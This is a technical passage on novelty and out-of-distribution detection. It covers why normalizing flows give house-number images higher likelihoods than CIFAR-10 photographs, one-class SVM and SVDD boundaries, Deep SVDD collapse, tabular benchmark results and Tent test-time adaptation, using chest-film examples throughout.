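A *normalizing flow* is a neural network that learns a density for data with thousands of dimensions. It is an invertible function f that turns each image x into an equally long list of numbers z = f(x). Training adjusts f so that the transformed training images resemble draws from a standard Gaussian, whose density has a simple formula. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the original image:

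log p(x) = log p_Gauss(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term measures how much f stretches space around x. If f doubles distances along a line, it spreads the probability in an interval of length 1 over a length of 2, so the density at x is twice the density at z. In more dimensions, the determinant gives the change in volume.

Computing this determinant is slow for an arbitrary network, so designers build flows from layers whose determinants are quick to compute. In a *coupling layer*, half of the numbers pass through unchanged and determine how to scale and shift the other half. Anyone who has the output can undo the step, and the determinant is the product of the scaling factors.

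The *likelihood* of an input is the density that a model assigns to it, and researchers train a flow to maximize the likelihood of the training images. A flow can compute the exact likelihood of any image, while many other generative models provide only a lower bound or no value at all, so flows seemed ideal for Bishop's rule.

### Flows rate house numbers as more probable than photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried this with two collections of small colour images. CIFAR-10 has photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and SVHN has house numbers cropped from street views. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

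*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) reports an AUROC of 0.064 for this pair of datasets with Glow, a well-known flow. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) points out that the house number therefore had the higher likelihood in about 94% of random image pairs. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports an even lower AUROC of 0.026 with a later flow.

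Swapping the two collections removes the problem. In Kim and Yoon's tests, a flow trained on house numbers detected CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.997. Flagging the most probable inputs instead of the least probable would fix the first case but make detection fail in the second, so designers would have to know in advance which case they faced.

### Why the likelihoods mislead

Images of house numbers are simpler than most photographs because they usually show a few strokes on a smooth background. Likelihood is closely related to compression, because the best code for a distribution uses about −log₂ p bits for an input of probability p. Smooth images compress well under almost any scheme that exploits the similarity of neighbouring pixels, and a flow trained on photographs learns that similarity. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that their models seemed to capture such low-level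 statistics rather than what an image shows.

Kim and Yoon tested the role of simplicity by adding random noise to the house numbers, which makes them more complex but leaves them legible. Once the noise reached about 1% of the brightness range, the AUROC rose to nearly 1.

They build on a formula from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. Let P be the distribution of familiar inputs, Q that of unfamiliar ones, and p_θ the model. The average log-likelihood of familiar inputs minus that of unfamiliar ones is

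KL(Q‖p_θ) − KL(P‖p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model fits a distribution. In a well-trained model, KL(P‖p_θ) is small. House numbers are less varied than photographs, so H(Q) − H(P) is negative. If its magnitude is larger than KL(Q‖p_θ), the house numbers have a higher average likelihood than the photographs.

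Another explanation is that familiar inputs do not normally have the highest density. In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, the density at the centre is e⁵⁰⁰ times as high as at a distance of 31.6 (the square root of 1,000). Yet nearly all samples lie at about that distance, because there is far more space there than near the centre. An input at the exact centre would have the highest density but would be very unusual. Inputs whose density is close to that of ordinary samples are called *typical*.

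Suppose unfamiliar inputs come from the same Gaussian shrunk by 5%, so they lie about 30.0 from the centre. Even the true density, which has no estimation error, then has an AUROC of only about 0.05. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a density threshold catches almost none of the unfamiliar inputs, while a test that flags inputs unusually near or far from the centre catches about 61%. Nalisnick and colleagues traced their result to a similar pattern, in which the pixel values of house numbers have roughly the same average as those of CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less.

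Density also depends on the choice of coordinates, so Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect model can fail. Suppose familiar inputs lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so that values near 1 are the densest. If an engineer records u = x³ instead, the density becomes 2/(3x), and values near 0 are now the densest. Cubing loses no information, since the cube root recovers x, but it reverses the ranking. Image formats involve similar choices, because they usually store a power of the light's intensity rather than the intensity itself.

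Lily Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) instead attribute these failures to errors in the models. Photographs of animals and vehicles almost never look like house numbers, so the true density of house numbers under the distribution of those photographs should be close to zero. A change of coordinates cannot make a zero density positive. They argue that the examples in which a perfect model fails require familiar and unfamiliar inputs to overlap, which is implausible for photographs and house numbers.

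This seems right for such distinct images, but the error can be too small to notice. Suppose house numbers occupy a volume e¹⁰⁰⁰ times smaller than photographs do. A model that wrongly assigns them e⁻⁹⁰⁰ of its probability gives them a density about e¹⁰⁰ times that of photographs. It still fits the photographs almost perfectly, and no realistic number of extra photographs would reveal the mistake. Simple images occupy so little volume that even a tiny estimation error can give them a high density.

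Newer models can make similar mistakes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. This type of image generator learns by removing noise from pictures. The model often accurately reconstructed noisy pictures of textures it had never trained on, so its training loss could not identify them as unfamiliar. The loss did reasonably well at detecting pictures of plants and animals from another collection.

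The failure is rare outside images. Kim and colleagues tested flows on 47 tabular data sets and found an average AUROC of 0.86. They count a result as a failure only if most other detectors do clearly better, since a low AUROC may just mean that the task is hard. They attribute the difference from images to the tables' lower dimension (most have fewer than 100 columns) and to weaker correlation between columns than between neighbouring pixels.

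### The ratio argument

Li and colleagues make a more general objection, which applies even if the estimate of p(x) is perfect. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is unfamiliar depends on p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x), and density provides only the denominator. This is the ratio in the Neyman–Pearson lemma, without the assumption that the numerator is constant. Unlike density alone, the ratio does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor.

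In their example, familiar inputs follow N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar inputs follow N(2, 1). The ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar density is e^(2x−2), which rises with x, so the best detector flags only large values. A density threshold also flags very negative values. At x = −3 the familiar density is low, but the ratio is e⁻⁸, so the input is almost certainly familiar. The best detector has an AUROC of 0.92, and the density threshold has an AUROC of 0.86.

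In this example, a model that fits the familiar inputs worse can be better at detecting unfamiliar ones. Suppose the designers model the familiar inputs as a bell curve with variance 1 and mean μ. The correct value, μ = 0, gives an AUROC of 0.86. As μ moves towards minus infinity, the fit gets worse without limit, but low density comes to mean large x, and the AUROC approaches 0.92.

The loss from ignoring the numerator can be much larger. *FLatS* (2023), a paper on likelihood-ratio detectors, gives an example in which familiar inputs come from N(0, 1) and unfamiliar inputs come from a normal distribution with the same mean and a tenth of the standard deviation. The ratio of unfamiliar to familiar density is 10 at the centre and almost zero at x = 1. Familiar inputs are also densest at the centre, so a density threshold has an AUROC of about 0.06.

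Li and colleagues found the same conflict in a real model. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians, one per class, to ImageNet features from ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18. They gradually replaced the fitted covariance matrix, which describes how features vary together, with one that treats all features as independent and equally variable. As they did so, the fit to familiar images steadily worsened while detection of new classes steadily improved. For flows trained on photographs of faces, detection of CIFAR-10 images improved with the fit at first, then declined.

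Järve and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about good density models. On CIFAR-10 features, when the unfamiliar images looked similar to the training images, the AUROC was 0.60 for a kernel estimate, 0.69 for a single Gaussian and 0.87 for a diffusion model. On features from 200 ImageNet classes, however, the diffusion model got 0.52 and the single Gaussian 0.71. Järve and colleagues suggest the diffusion model may have been too small or poorly tuned. The two studies are compatible because, by the ratio argument, a better fit can help or hurt depending on where the unfamiliar inputs lie.

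The level of detail in a model matters too. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If the model learns the frequency of each breed, it assigns a typical dog a probability 100 times lower than a typical cat's, although both are familiar. Modeling only the frequencies of "dog" and "cat" would work better for detecting other species, but that requires knowing which differences matter.

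*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) describes the ratio as optimal but its numerator, p(x | unfamiliar), as hard to obtain, so practical methods use substitutes. If a batch of deployment inputs is available, *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (2022) estimates the ratio with a classifier instead of density estimation, because it finds that density estimation does not scale to many dimensions.

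Density can still be a good substitute for the ratio. If p(x) is close to zero and unfamiliar inputs are at all plausible at x, the ratio is large whatever its exact numerator. But density is optimal if unfamiliar inputs are uniformly distributed, which is a strange assumption for raw images because nearly every point in pixel space looks like television static. A density threshold on pixels is therefore ideal for detecting static, which is much easier than detecting tuberculosis.

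### Attempts to repair the likelihood

Researchers have tried to correct the likelihood in several ways:

- Typicality tests flag inputs whose likelihood, or distance from the centre after the flow's transformation, is unusually high or low.
- Likelihood-ratio methods divide by the likelihood from a second, more general model, so that simplicity raises both likelihoods and largely cancels out.
- Complexity corrections, which Serrà and colleagues proposed, use the size of the compressed image file in place of the second model.
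- Combined methods such as Morningstar and colleagues' collect several statistics from a model and estimate how common those values were in training, for example with a kernel estimate.

Kim and Yoon compared methods of each type using the same kind of flow, and added one of their own. Their method uses features from a network pretrained on ImageNet to find the training image most similar to the input. It then adds noise to the input, adding more when the match is weaker, and computes the likelihood of the noisy image. Noise raises entropy, so unfamiliar images no longer get a high likelihood just because they are simple.

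The table gives AUROCs for four of the ten pairs, with the familiar collection first. "Faces" are photographs of celebrities, and "digits" are handwritten.

| Score | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, faces | House numbers, CIFAR-10 | Digits, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.997 | 0.979 |
| Complexity correction | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.991 | 0.341 |
| Typicality of distance | 0.934 | 0.378 | 0.990 | 0.006 |
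| Typicality of likelihood | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.994 | 0.969 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.964 | 0.087 |
| Several statistics combined | 0.892 | 0.405 | 0.993 | 0.992 |
| Similarity-scaled noise | 0.992 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Similarity alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every correction greatly improves the detection of house numbers, but most do badly on some other pair of datasets. The distance-based typicality test scores 0.934 on house numbers but 0.006 on clothing, where the uncorrected likelihood worked well. We would expect this from the ratio argument, since each correction makes its own assumption about how unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data.

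Li and colleagues point out that typicality also depends on which statistic the designers choose. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, a point whose coordinates all equal 1 is 31.6 from the centre, so it looks typical by distance. But its coordinates average 1, while those of ordinary samples average within about 0.1 of zero, so it looks atypical by that measure. The centre itself looks typical by its average but not by distance.

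The noise method does well on all four pairs, but the likelihood seems to contribute little, since similarity to the closest training image does at least as well without the flow (last row). A variant that gave the flow only the noise also worked, with an AUROC of 0.994 on house numbers. Kim and Yoon do not claim to beat similarity alone in this comparison.

The noise method did help when the similarities were replaced with artificial, less informative ones. With house numbers as the familiar inputs and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar ones, it scored 0.82, compared with 0.76 for the artificial similarities alone. However, it still did worse than the flow's ordinary likelihood on the unaltered image, which scores 0.997 on this pair.

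The best score in the table thus comes from a nearest-neighbour method applied to learned features. Full density models can also work on features. Järve and colleagues' diffusion model, trained on CIFAR-10 features instead of pixels, detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.93, about the same as nearest-neighbour distance on those features. But as with adapted features, even a perfect density estimate will miss tuberculosis films if the features do not preserve what distinguishes them.

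## One-class classification: draw a boundary without estimating the density

A one-class classifier does the same job as a density threshold without estimating how probable any film is. It only draws a boundary around the familiar films, and films from a new scanner could fall outside it as easily as films showing tuberculosis.

The case for this approach starts from a principle of Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, that you should never solve a more general problem than you need to. *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues, 2000) applied this principle to detectors. A density estimate has to be right everywhere, but a hospital that flags the oddest 5% of films only needs to know which side of the boundary each film falls on. If the estimate is ten times too high in the middle of the familiar region, no decision changes, so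 any data and effort used to get the middle right are wasted.

Some distributions have no density. If every training film has the same value in one corner pixel, the films lie on a flat slice of pixel space with no volume. No finite density can describe them, but a region containing the slice still has a well-defined probability.

The probability of a given region also stays the same when the coordinates change, unlike the density. In the earlier example with density 2x, values above ½ have a probability of 75%. After cubing, the same values lie above ⅛, and their probability is still 75%.

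### The one-class support vector machine

In 1963 Vapnik and Lerner proposed describing a data set by a plane that separates it from the origin. Schölkopf and colleagues suggest that work on the idea stopped for more than three decades because the boundary had to be flat, with every training example on the same side. Their one-class support vector machine (SVM) removes both restrictions.

It bends the boundary by means of a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

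k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / c)

This is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones, and the width c controls how quickly it falls with distance. The kernel equals the dot product Φ(x) · Φ(y), where Φ maps inputs into a space with many more dimensions. The algorithm only needs dot products, so it doesn't have to compute Φ.

In the new space, every film lies at distance 1 from the origin, because k(x, x) = 1. Any two films are less than 90 degrees apart, because their similarity is positive. A plane can therefore separate all the training films from the origin. A film unlike any of them is almost at right angles to them all, so it falls on the same side as the origin.

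The one-class SVM looks for a plane that is far from the origin but still has most of the n training films beyond it:

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to w · Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The vector w is perpendicular to the plane, and the plane's distance from the origin is ρ/‖w‖. Minimising the first two terms moves the plane away from the origin, because their lowest value for a plane at a given distance is minus half that distance squared. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which film i falls short of the plane, and the setting ν, between 0 and 1, determines the penalty for that shortfall.

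The solution is a weighted sum of training films, w = Σᵢ αᵢ Φ(xᵢ), which gives the decision function

f(x) = sign(Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − ρ)

A positive sign means "inside". The weights αᵢ are chosen to minimise Σᵢⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), provided that they sum to 1 and each lies between 0 and 1/(νn). Similar pairs raise the total, so films that differ from one another, often near the edge, tend to get more weight. Films with a weight above zero are called *support vectors*, and the rest do not affect the boundary.

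The four films from the density example have brightness 4, 5, 5 and 6. With c = 2 and ν = 0.25, the films at 4 and 6 each get a weight of ½, and the two at 5 get none. The weighted sum is 0.57 at brightness 4 and 6, 0.61 at 5, and 0.07 at 8. With ρ = 0.57, the inside region runs from 4 to 6. Removing the two films at 5, where the density is highest, would not move the boundary.

### What ν controls

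Any training film that falls outside the boundary has the maximum weight, 1/(νn). Since the weights sum to 1, at most νn films can have it. With 2,000 films and ν = 0.05, the maximum weight is 1/100, so at most 100 films fall outside. There must also be at least 100 support vectors, because the weights of fewer could not add up to 1.

In a toy example with ν = 0.1, Schölkopf and colleagues found that 3% of the points fell outside the boundary and 24% were support vectors. Both shares approach ν as the data set grows, given mild conditions on the data and the kernel. This limit applies to the training films, however. A tight boundary may flag a larger share of new films, so Schölkopf and colleagues advise using a threshold somewhat below ρ.

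At ν = 1, the maximum weight is 1/n. Since n weights must sum to 1, every film gets exactly 1/n, and the decision function becomes

f(x) = sign((1/n) Σᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − ρ)

This is a kernel density estimate with a threshold, apart from a constant factor. At ν = 1, the optimisation allows every training film to fall outside the boundary, so the designers would have to choose a useful ρ themselves. With a lower ν, more training films in the crowded middle can get zero weight, but the score is still a sum of bumps centred on training films.

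So the bandwidth problem remains, with c in place of h. When Schölkopf and colleagues reduced c from 0.5 to 0.1 in their toy example, a few stray points that the method had ignored began to shape the boundary. They left the choice of c as an open problem.

They also used the method to find odd examples in a collection of handwritten digits. Most of the 20 worst-scoring digits were atypical or mislabelled. To catch the mislabelled ones, they had to append each digit's label to its image, because a clearly written 3 looks normal even when it is labelled 8.

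### Enclosing the data in a ball

*Support Vector Data Description* (SVDD; Tax and Duin, 2004) bounds the familiar data with a ball instead of a plane. It finds the smallest ball that holds most of the training examples. A smaller ball should leave less room for outliers, as an earlier paper, *Uniform object generation*, explains.

In the notation of Chang, Lee and Lin, the ball has centre a and radius R, and the problem is to

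minimise R² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to ‖Φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

A new input is an outlier if its squared distance from the center a exceeds R². Without slack, the ball would have to hold every training point, which would make it very sensitive to bad data. For example, without a kernel, the smallest ball around the four films is the interval from 4 to 6, and a single corrupted film with brightness 20 would stretch it to cover 4 to 20. C sets the penalty for leaving such a film outside. Tax and Duin's method can also use known outliers, if any are available, to tighten the ball.

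With a Gaussian kernel, the ball and the plane give the same boundary. The centre is again a weighted sum of training films, a = Σᵢ αᵢ Φ(xᵢ), so the squared distance of a new film from it is

‖Φ(x) − a‖² = 1 − 2 Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + ‖a‖²

Only the middle term depends on x, and it contains the same kernel sum as the one-class SVM. The best weights are also the same if C = 1/(νn), so a film is too far from the centre exactly when its kernel sum is too low.

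### Deep SVDD and the danger of collapse

Kernel methods work poorly on images. For 10,000 training films, the full table of pairwise similarities has 100 million entries. More seriously, a Gaussian kernel on pixels compares films point by point, so two healthy chests in slightly different positions may be rated less similar than a healthy chest and a sick one in the same position.

Ruff and colleagues introduced Deep SVDD in 2018 to learn better features and the ball together. A neural network f_θ turns each film into a shorter list of numbers, and training adjusts its parameters θ to minimise

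average of ‖f_θ(x) − c‖² + a regularisation term

Here c is a fixed centre (no longer the kernel width), typically the average of the network's initial outputs. The novelty score is the distance from c.

A useless network can minimise this objective perfectly. If the last layer multiplies its input by zero and adds the centre c, the network maps every training film exactly to c. It also maps every tuberculosis film to c, so all the scores tie and the AUROC is 0.5. An ordinary classifier that collapsed like this would get most of its training labels wrong, but here every training example has the same label, so the training loss doesn't penalise the collapse.

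*CA²* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual precautions against collapse: removing the network's added constants (biases), stopping training early, and clipping gradients, which limits the size of each update. Removing the biases helps because many networks consist only of multiplications, additions and a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without biases, doubling every pixel value in such a network doubles its output. The network therefore cannot send all possible films to the same point unless that point is zero, so designers place c away from zero. Early stopping and clipping only keep training from getting as far as a collapse.

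Even without a collapse, a single centre fits several classes poorly. The training hospital's films show clear lungs, pneumonia or effusion, and pulling all three groups towards one point can erase differences that would help identify a fourth group.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested this kind of training on ResNet-50 features learned from ImageNet, with between 2 and 1,024 familiar classes. Pulling the features towards one centre left the average AUROC at 0.885, the same as for nearest-neighbour distance on the original features, even though the researchers reported the best result from any point in training. Designers could not identify that point without unfamiliar examples. Pulling each image towards the average of its five nearest neighbours worked better, raising the AUROC from 0.756 to 0.786 with 1,024 classes.

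### Contrastive methods

Around 2020, contrastive learning gave one-class detectors much better features. The network learns to give similar outputs to two altered copies of the same training image, for example with different crops and colours, and different outputs to other images. Collapse is no longer a good solution, because mapping every image to one point would give different images the same output.

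Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, added rotated copies of the training images and trained the network to treat them as different images and to identify the rotation. Rotation was known to harm ordinary contrastive learning, but here the rotated copies stand in for unfamiliar images. The basic novelty score is low when an image's output vector closely resembles that of some training image and has a large norm (length). The full method combines such scores over all the rotations.

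The standard test trains on one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counts the other nine as unfamiliar. Averaged over the ten choices, CSI had an AUROC of 0.943, compared with 0.901 for the best earlier method, 0.648 for Deep SVDD and 0.588 for the one-class SVM. With cars as the familiar class, the one-class SVM scored 0.409, worse than guessing. Part of CSI's lead over Deep SVDD may come from its larger network, since the Deep SVDD figure is from an earlier paper that used a much smaller one.

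CSI is now mainly of historical interest because later work has often started from networks pretrained on large image collections. But it had already moved away from Vapnik's argument for avoiding density estimation, since it compares a new image with its nearest training image, as a nearest-neighbour density method would, and most of the improvement came from the features. The choice of rotation is also a guess about what unfamiliar inputs look like. It is reasonable for cars, which look strange upside down, but not for the many microscope slides that look equally normal either way up.

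### Drawing the boundary still requires a guess about outliers

Whether the boundary really is the easier problem depends on what it is supposed to enclose. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, define the familiar region as a *density level set*, the inputs x for which

h(x) = p_train(x) / p_ref(x) > t

Here t is a threshold and p_ref is a reference distribution that the designers choose. They show that finding this region is equivalent to an ordinary two-class problem. Suppose the designers mix training films with artificial inputs drawn from p_ref, so that a share s of the mixture is real. By Bayes' rule,

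P(real | x) = s h(x) / (s h(x) + 1 − s)

This is above ½ exactly when h(x) > (1 − s)/s. If there are four real films for every artificial input, s = 0.8, and the best possible classifier puts its boundary where h(x) = 0.25.

This result partly supports Vapnik's principle, because the classifier only has to put each input on the right side of ½. It also lets designers evaluate a boundary without knowing the true region, by measuring its error in separating held-out films from fresh artificial inputs. Steinwart and colleagues prove that as this error approaches its minimum, the region approaches the true level set.

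How quickly the misplaced region shrinks as the excess error falls depends on how steeply the density ratio drops at the boundary. If it drops steeply, a nearly optimal classifier must have the boundary nearly in the right place, but if it tapers off slowly, the boundary can be far from its proper place with little effect on the error. In one intermediate case, the bound on the misplaced region shrinks only with the square root of the excess error, so a bound ten times smaller requires an excess error a hundred times smaller.

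The more basic difficulty is choosing the reference distribution p_ref. Steinwart and colleagues stress that the reference and the threshold together determine what counts as an anomaly, and that many popular methods implicitly use a uniform reference. The argument for the smallest ball makes a similar assumption, since a small volume is an advantage in itself only if outliers are equally likely everywhere.

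What counts as uniform depends on the coordinates, so drawing a boundary doesn't avoid the problem it was meant to avoid. Suppose again that familiar inputs have density 2x between 0 and 1, and that a detector should accept the smallest region holding 75% of them. That region is x above 0.5, so the detector flags low values. If an engineer records u = x³ instead, the smallest region is u below 0.65, which means x below 0.87, so the detector flags high values. The two detectors have the same false-alarm rate but never flag the same input.

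Cubing changes which region is the smallest, although, as Schölkopf and colleagues correctly note, it does not change the probability of any particular region. They also acknowledge that their measure of smallness depends on the kernel. A Gaussian kernel depends on the distances between inputs, which also change with the coordinates.

Uniform artificial inputs are also of little use for training a classifier in high dimensions. If familiar inputs fill half the range of each of 100 features, they occupy one part in 2¹⁰⁰ of the space. A million artificial inputs would almost certainly all fall outside that region, leaving a wide gap in which the boundary could go almost anywhere. The method of Steinwart and colleagues allows any reference distribution that designers can sample from, so they could choose one closer to real outliers, but they would then have to guess what unfamiliar inputs look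 like, as with the likelihood ratio.

### Density and boundary methods on 47 tables

Vapnik's principle implies that estimating the whole density should put a method at a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues' study of flows on tabular data allows a direct comparison, because they also tested 13 other detectors, including the one-class SVM and Deep SVDD.

They used all 47 tabular datasets in the benchmark collection ADBench, to avoid picking favourable ones. They trained each detector on half of a dataset's normal rows and tested it on the other half plus all the anomalies. They repeated each test ten times. The table below gives the average rank of the flow and seven of its competitors among the 14 detectors.

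| Detector | How it scores an input | Mean AUROC | Mean AUPRC | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | Likelihood | 0.858 | 0.640 | 3.7 |
| DRL | Learned features for tabular data | 0.836 | 0.612 | 5.0 |
| Local outlier factor | Local density compared with that of its neighbours | 0.817 | 0.561 | 6.1 |
| Isolation forest | Number of random splits needed to isolate it | 0.801 | 0.506 | 6.2 |
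| Deep SVDD | Distance from a centre in learned features | 0.769 | 0.539 | 7.7 |
| One-class SVM | Weighted kernel sum | 0.656 | 0.383 | 10.3 |
| DAGMM | Gaussian mixture fitted to compressed inputs | 0.647 | 0.347 | 11.5 |
| GOAD | Consistency under random transformations | 0.609 | 0.411 | 10.6 |

The flow did best, even though it estimates the density, which is supposedly the harder problem. It was among the top two detectors on 40% of the tables and ranked ninth or lower on only 6%, whereas the one-class SVM ranked ninth or lower on 77%. On one table, about yeast proteins, the flow did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.465, but so did 8 of the 13 competitors. Deep SVDD scored 0.632 there, the largest margin by which any competitor beat the flow on any table.

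DAGMM also models a density but did slightly worse than the one-class SVM, so these results do not show that density estimation is better in general. Kim and colleagues also gave each method a single configuration for all 47 tables, choosing the one with the highest mean AUROC on those same tables. That probably hurt the one-class SVM, because the right kernel width can vary a lot from table to table. However, a hospital with no examples of tuberculosis could not use AUROC to choose a width for its own data.

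AUROC may also be a slightly unfair measure for a method designed to place only one boundary, because it evaluates the ranking of inputs across all thresholds. These include thresholds deep inside the familiar region, where the one-class SVM may give training films no weight.

Kim and colleagues also tested ten collections of *embeddings*, the features that pretrained networks compute from images and text. The flow beat the other deep detectors on nine of them. On CIFAR-10 embeddings, it had an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.910 for Deep SVDD. On photographs of factory products, the flow scored 0.910 and Deep SVDD 0.754. The exception was a set of film reviews, where the flow scored 0.501 and the best competitor 0.540. This comparison did not include the one-class SVM or the local outlier factor.

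### Why the flow does well on tables

Kim and colleagues offer evidence for both parts of their explanation, dimension and correlation. For dimension, they prove that if the coordinates of familiar inputs are independent, and each coordinate on average makes unfamiliar inputs look slightly more probable than familiar ones, the total gap in log-likelihood grows in proportion to the number of coordinates.

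They tested this by reducing images to fewer independent components before training a flow. With CIFAR-100 photographs as the familiar inputs and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones, the AUROC rose from 0.08 with 1,024 components to 0.35 with 30. The increase fits the theory, but 0.35 is still worse than random guessing, which scores 0.5. Many tabular datasets have more than 30 dimensions, so low dimension cannot be the whole explanation.

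To measure correlation, they estimated each data set's *intrinsic dimension*, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary. By one estimate, it is 11 for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, and 7 for a table of gamma-ray telescope measurements with 10 columns. For the CIFAR-10 embeddings it is 23 out of 512, a proportion between the other two, which may be why the flow works on them.

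Of the 28 tables where the flow ranked third or lower, 82% had an intrinsic dimension less than half the number of columns. That would be good evidence for the explanation if the share were clearly lower among the other 19 tables.

The contest between the flow and the boundary methods is also less clear-cut than it looks. Kim and colleagues used NICE, an early flow that stretches space by the same factor everywhere. The determinant term in its density formula is therefore the same for every input, which leaves

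log p(x) = constant − ½‖f(x)‖²

The low-density inputs are then those that land far from the origin, so flagging them amounts to drawing a ball around the familiar data, as Deep SVDD does. The two methods differ mainly in how they prevent collapse. NICE is invertible, so it cannot send two inputs to the same point, and squeezing all the data together would make the determinant term fall without limit. This protection may explain part of NICE's lead over Deep SVDD. RealNVP, a more flexible flow whose stretching varies from place to place, did worse than NICE on every overall measure.

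## Online adaptation: keep updating the classifier as inputs arrive

Online adaptation updates a classifier while it is in use, on the same inputs it has to classify. Domain adaptation refits the model once, whereas an online method keeps updating it as long as films arrive.

The main argument for online adaptation is that conditions keep changing. A model refitted to the new hospital using a month of films from January is out of date by July, when flu is rare and the scanner has new software. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, mention day turning to night and dust building up on a camera. *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation* (2024) gives the example of MRI scans, whose mix changes when the skiing season begins. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) calls domain adaptation restrictive because the adapted model works only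 on the distribution for which someone prepared data.

*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is based on the observation that even one unlabelled input gives a hint about the distribution it came from. For example, a grainy film is evidence about the scanner, regardless of the diagnosis.

Finally, the hospital may not have the training data that domain adaptation needs. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) notes that developers may distribute a model without its data for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit.

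### Tent: recompute the normalisation, then reduce the entropy

Many image networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which rescale each internal feature x in two steps:

x̄ = (x − μ) / σ

x′ = γ x̄ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, which an ordinary network keeps fixed after training, and γ and β are learned parameters. If a new scanner raises every value of a feature by 3, subtracting the stored μ no longer centres the feature. Recomputing μ from the current batch raises the mean by 3 too, so the shift cancels.

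Tent recomputes μ and σ for every batch and then adjusts γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, to reduce the average entropy of its predictions:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

The sum is over the classes c, and H is close to zero when nearly all the probability is on one class. Each update takes effect from the next batch. Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions are more often correct and damaged images tend to produce uncertain predictions.

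Tent was tested on CIFAR-10-C, which consists of CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog. At the highest severity, the unadapted network had an error rate of 40.8%. Recomputing the normalisation reduced it to 17.3%, and Tent reduced it to 14.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the normalisation, and the entropy step contributed the other three points. Domain-adversarial training, which also used the labelled training data, reached 18.3%. On ImageNet-C, which applies the same kinds of damage to ImageNet photographs, the entropy step lowered the error from 49.9% to 44.0%.

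Tent makes a classifier more confident, which is not much use when most of its answers are wrong. It failed on a harder change, where a network trained on handwritten digits was moved to house numbers. Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%, while a domain adaptation method achieved 38.7%.

### What an entropy step does to an uncertain film

With two classes, the effect is easy to calculate. Let z be the *logit*, the number that the network converts into a probability of pneumonia, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is log((1 − p)/p), which equals −z, and the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying them gives

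dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

Reducing the entropy means moving against this gradient, so a positive z rises and a negative z falls. At p = 0.60, z is 0.405 and the gradient is −0.097. If each step changed z by the size of the current gradient, ten steps would take p from 0.60 to 0.90.

The formula contains no label, so the update raises confidence equally for a pneumonia film at 0.60, which the classifier has right, and a tuberculosis film at 0.60, which it has wrong. Low confidence may have been the only sign that the tuberculosis film was unfamiliar, and a detector that uses the classifier's confidence as its score would lose it. Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, identify this push towards overconfidence as a central problem for streams that contain new classes.

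In practice the effect is less direct. All films share γ and β, so the other films in the batch can offset one film's effect on the update. The classifier also diagnoses each film before updating, so the false confidence appears in its diagnoses of later, similar films.

Wang and colleagues rely on this sharing to avoid a trivial solution in which each prediction assigns all the probability to whichever class was already ahead. The sharing does not rule out another trivial solution, in which the network gives every film the same label with high confidence.

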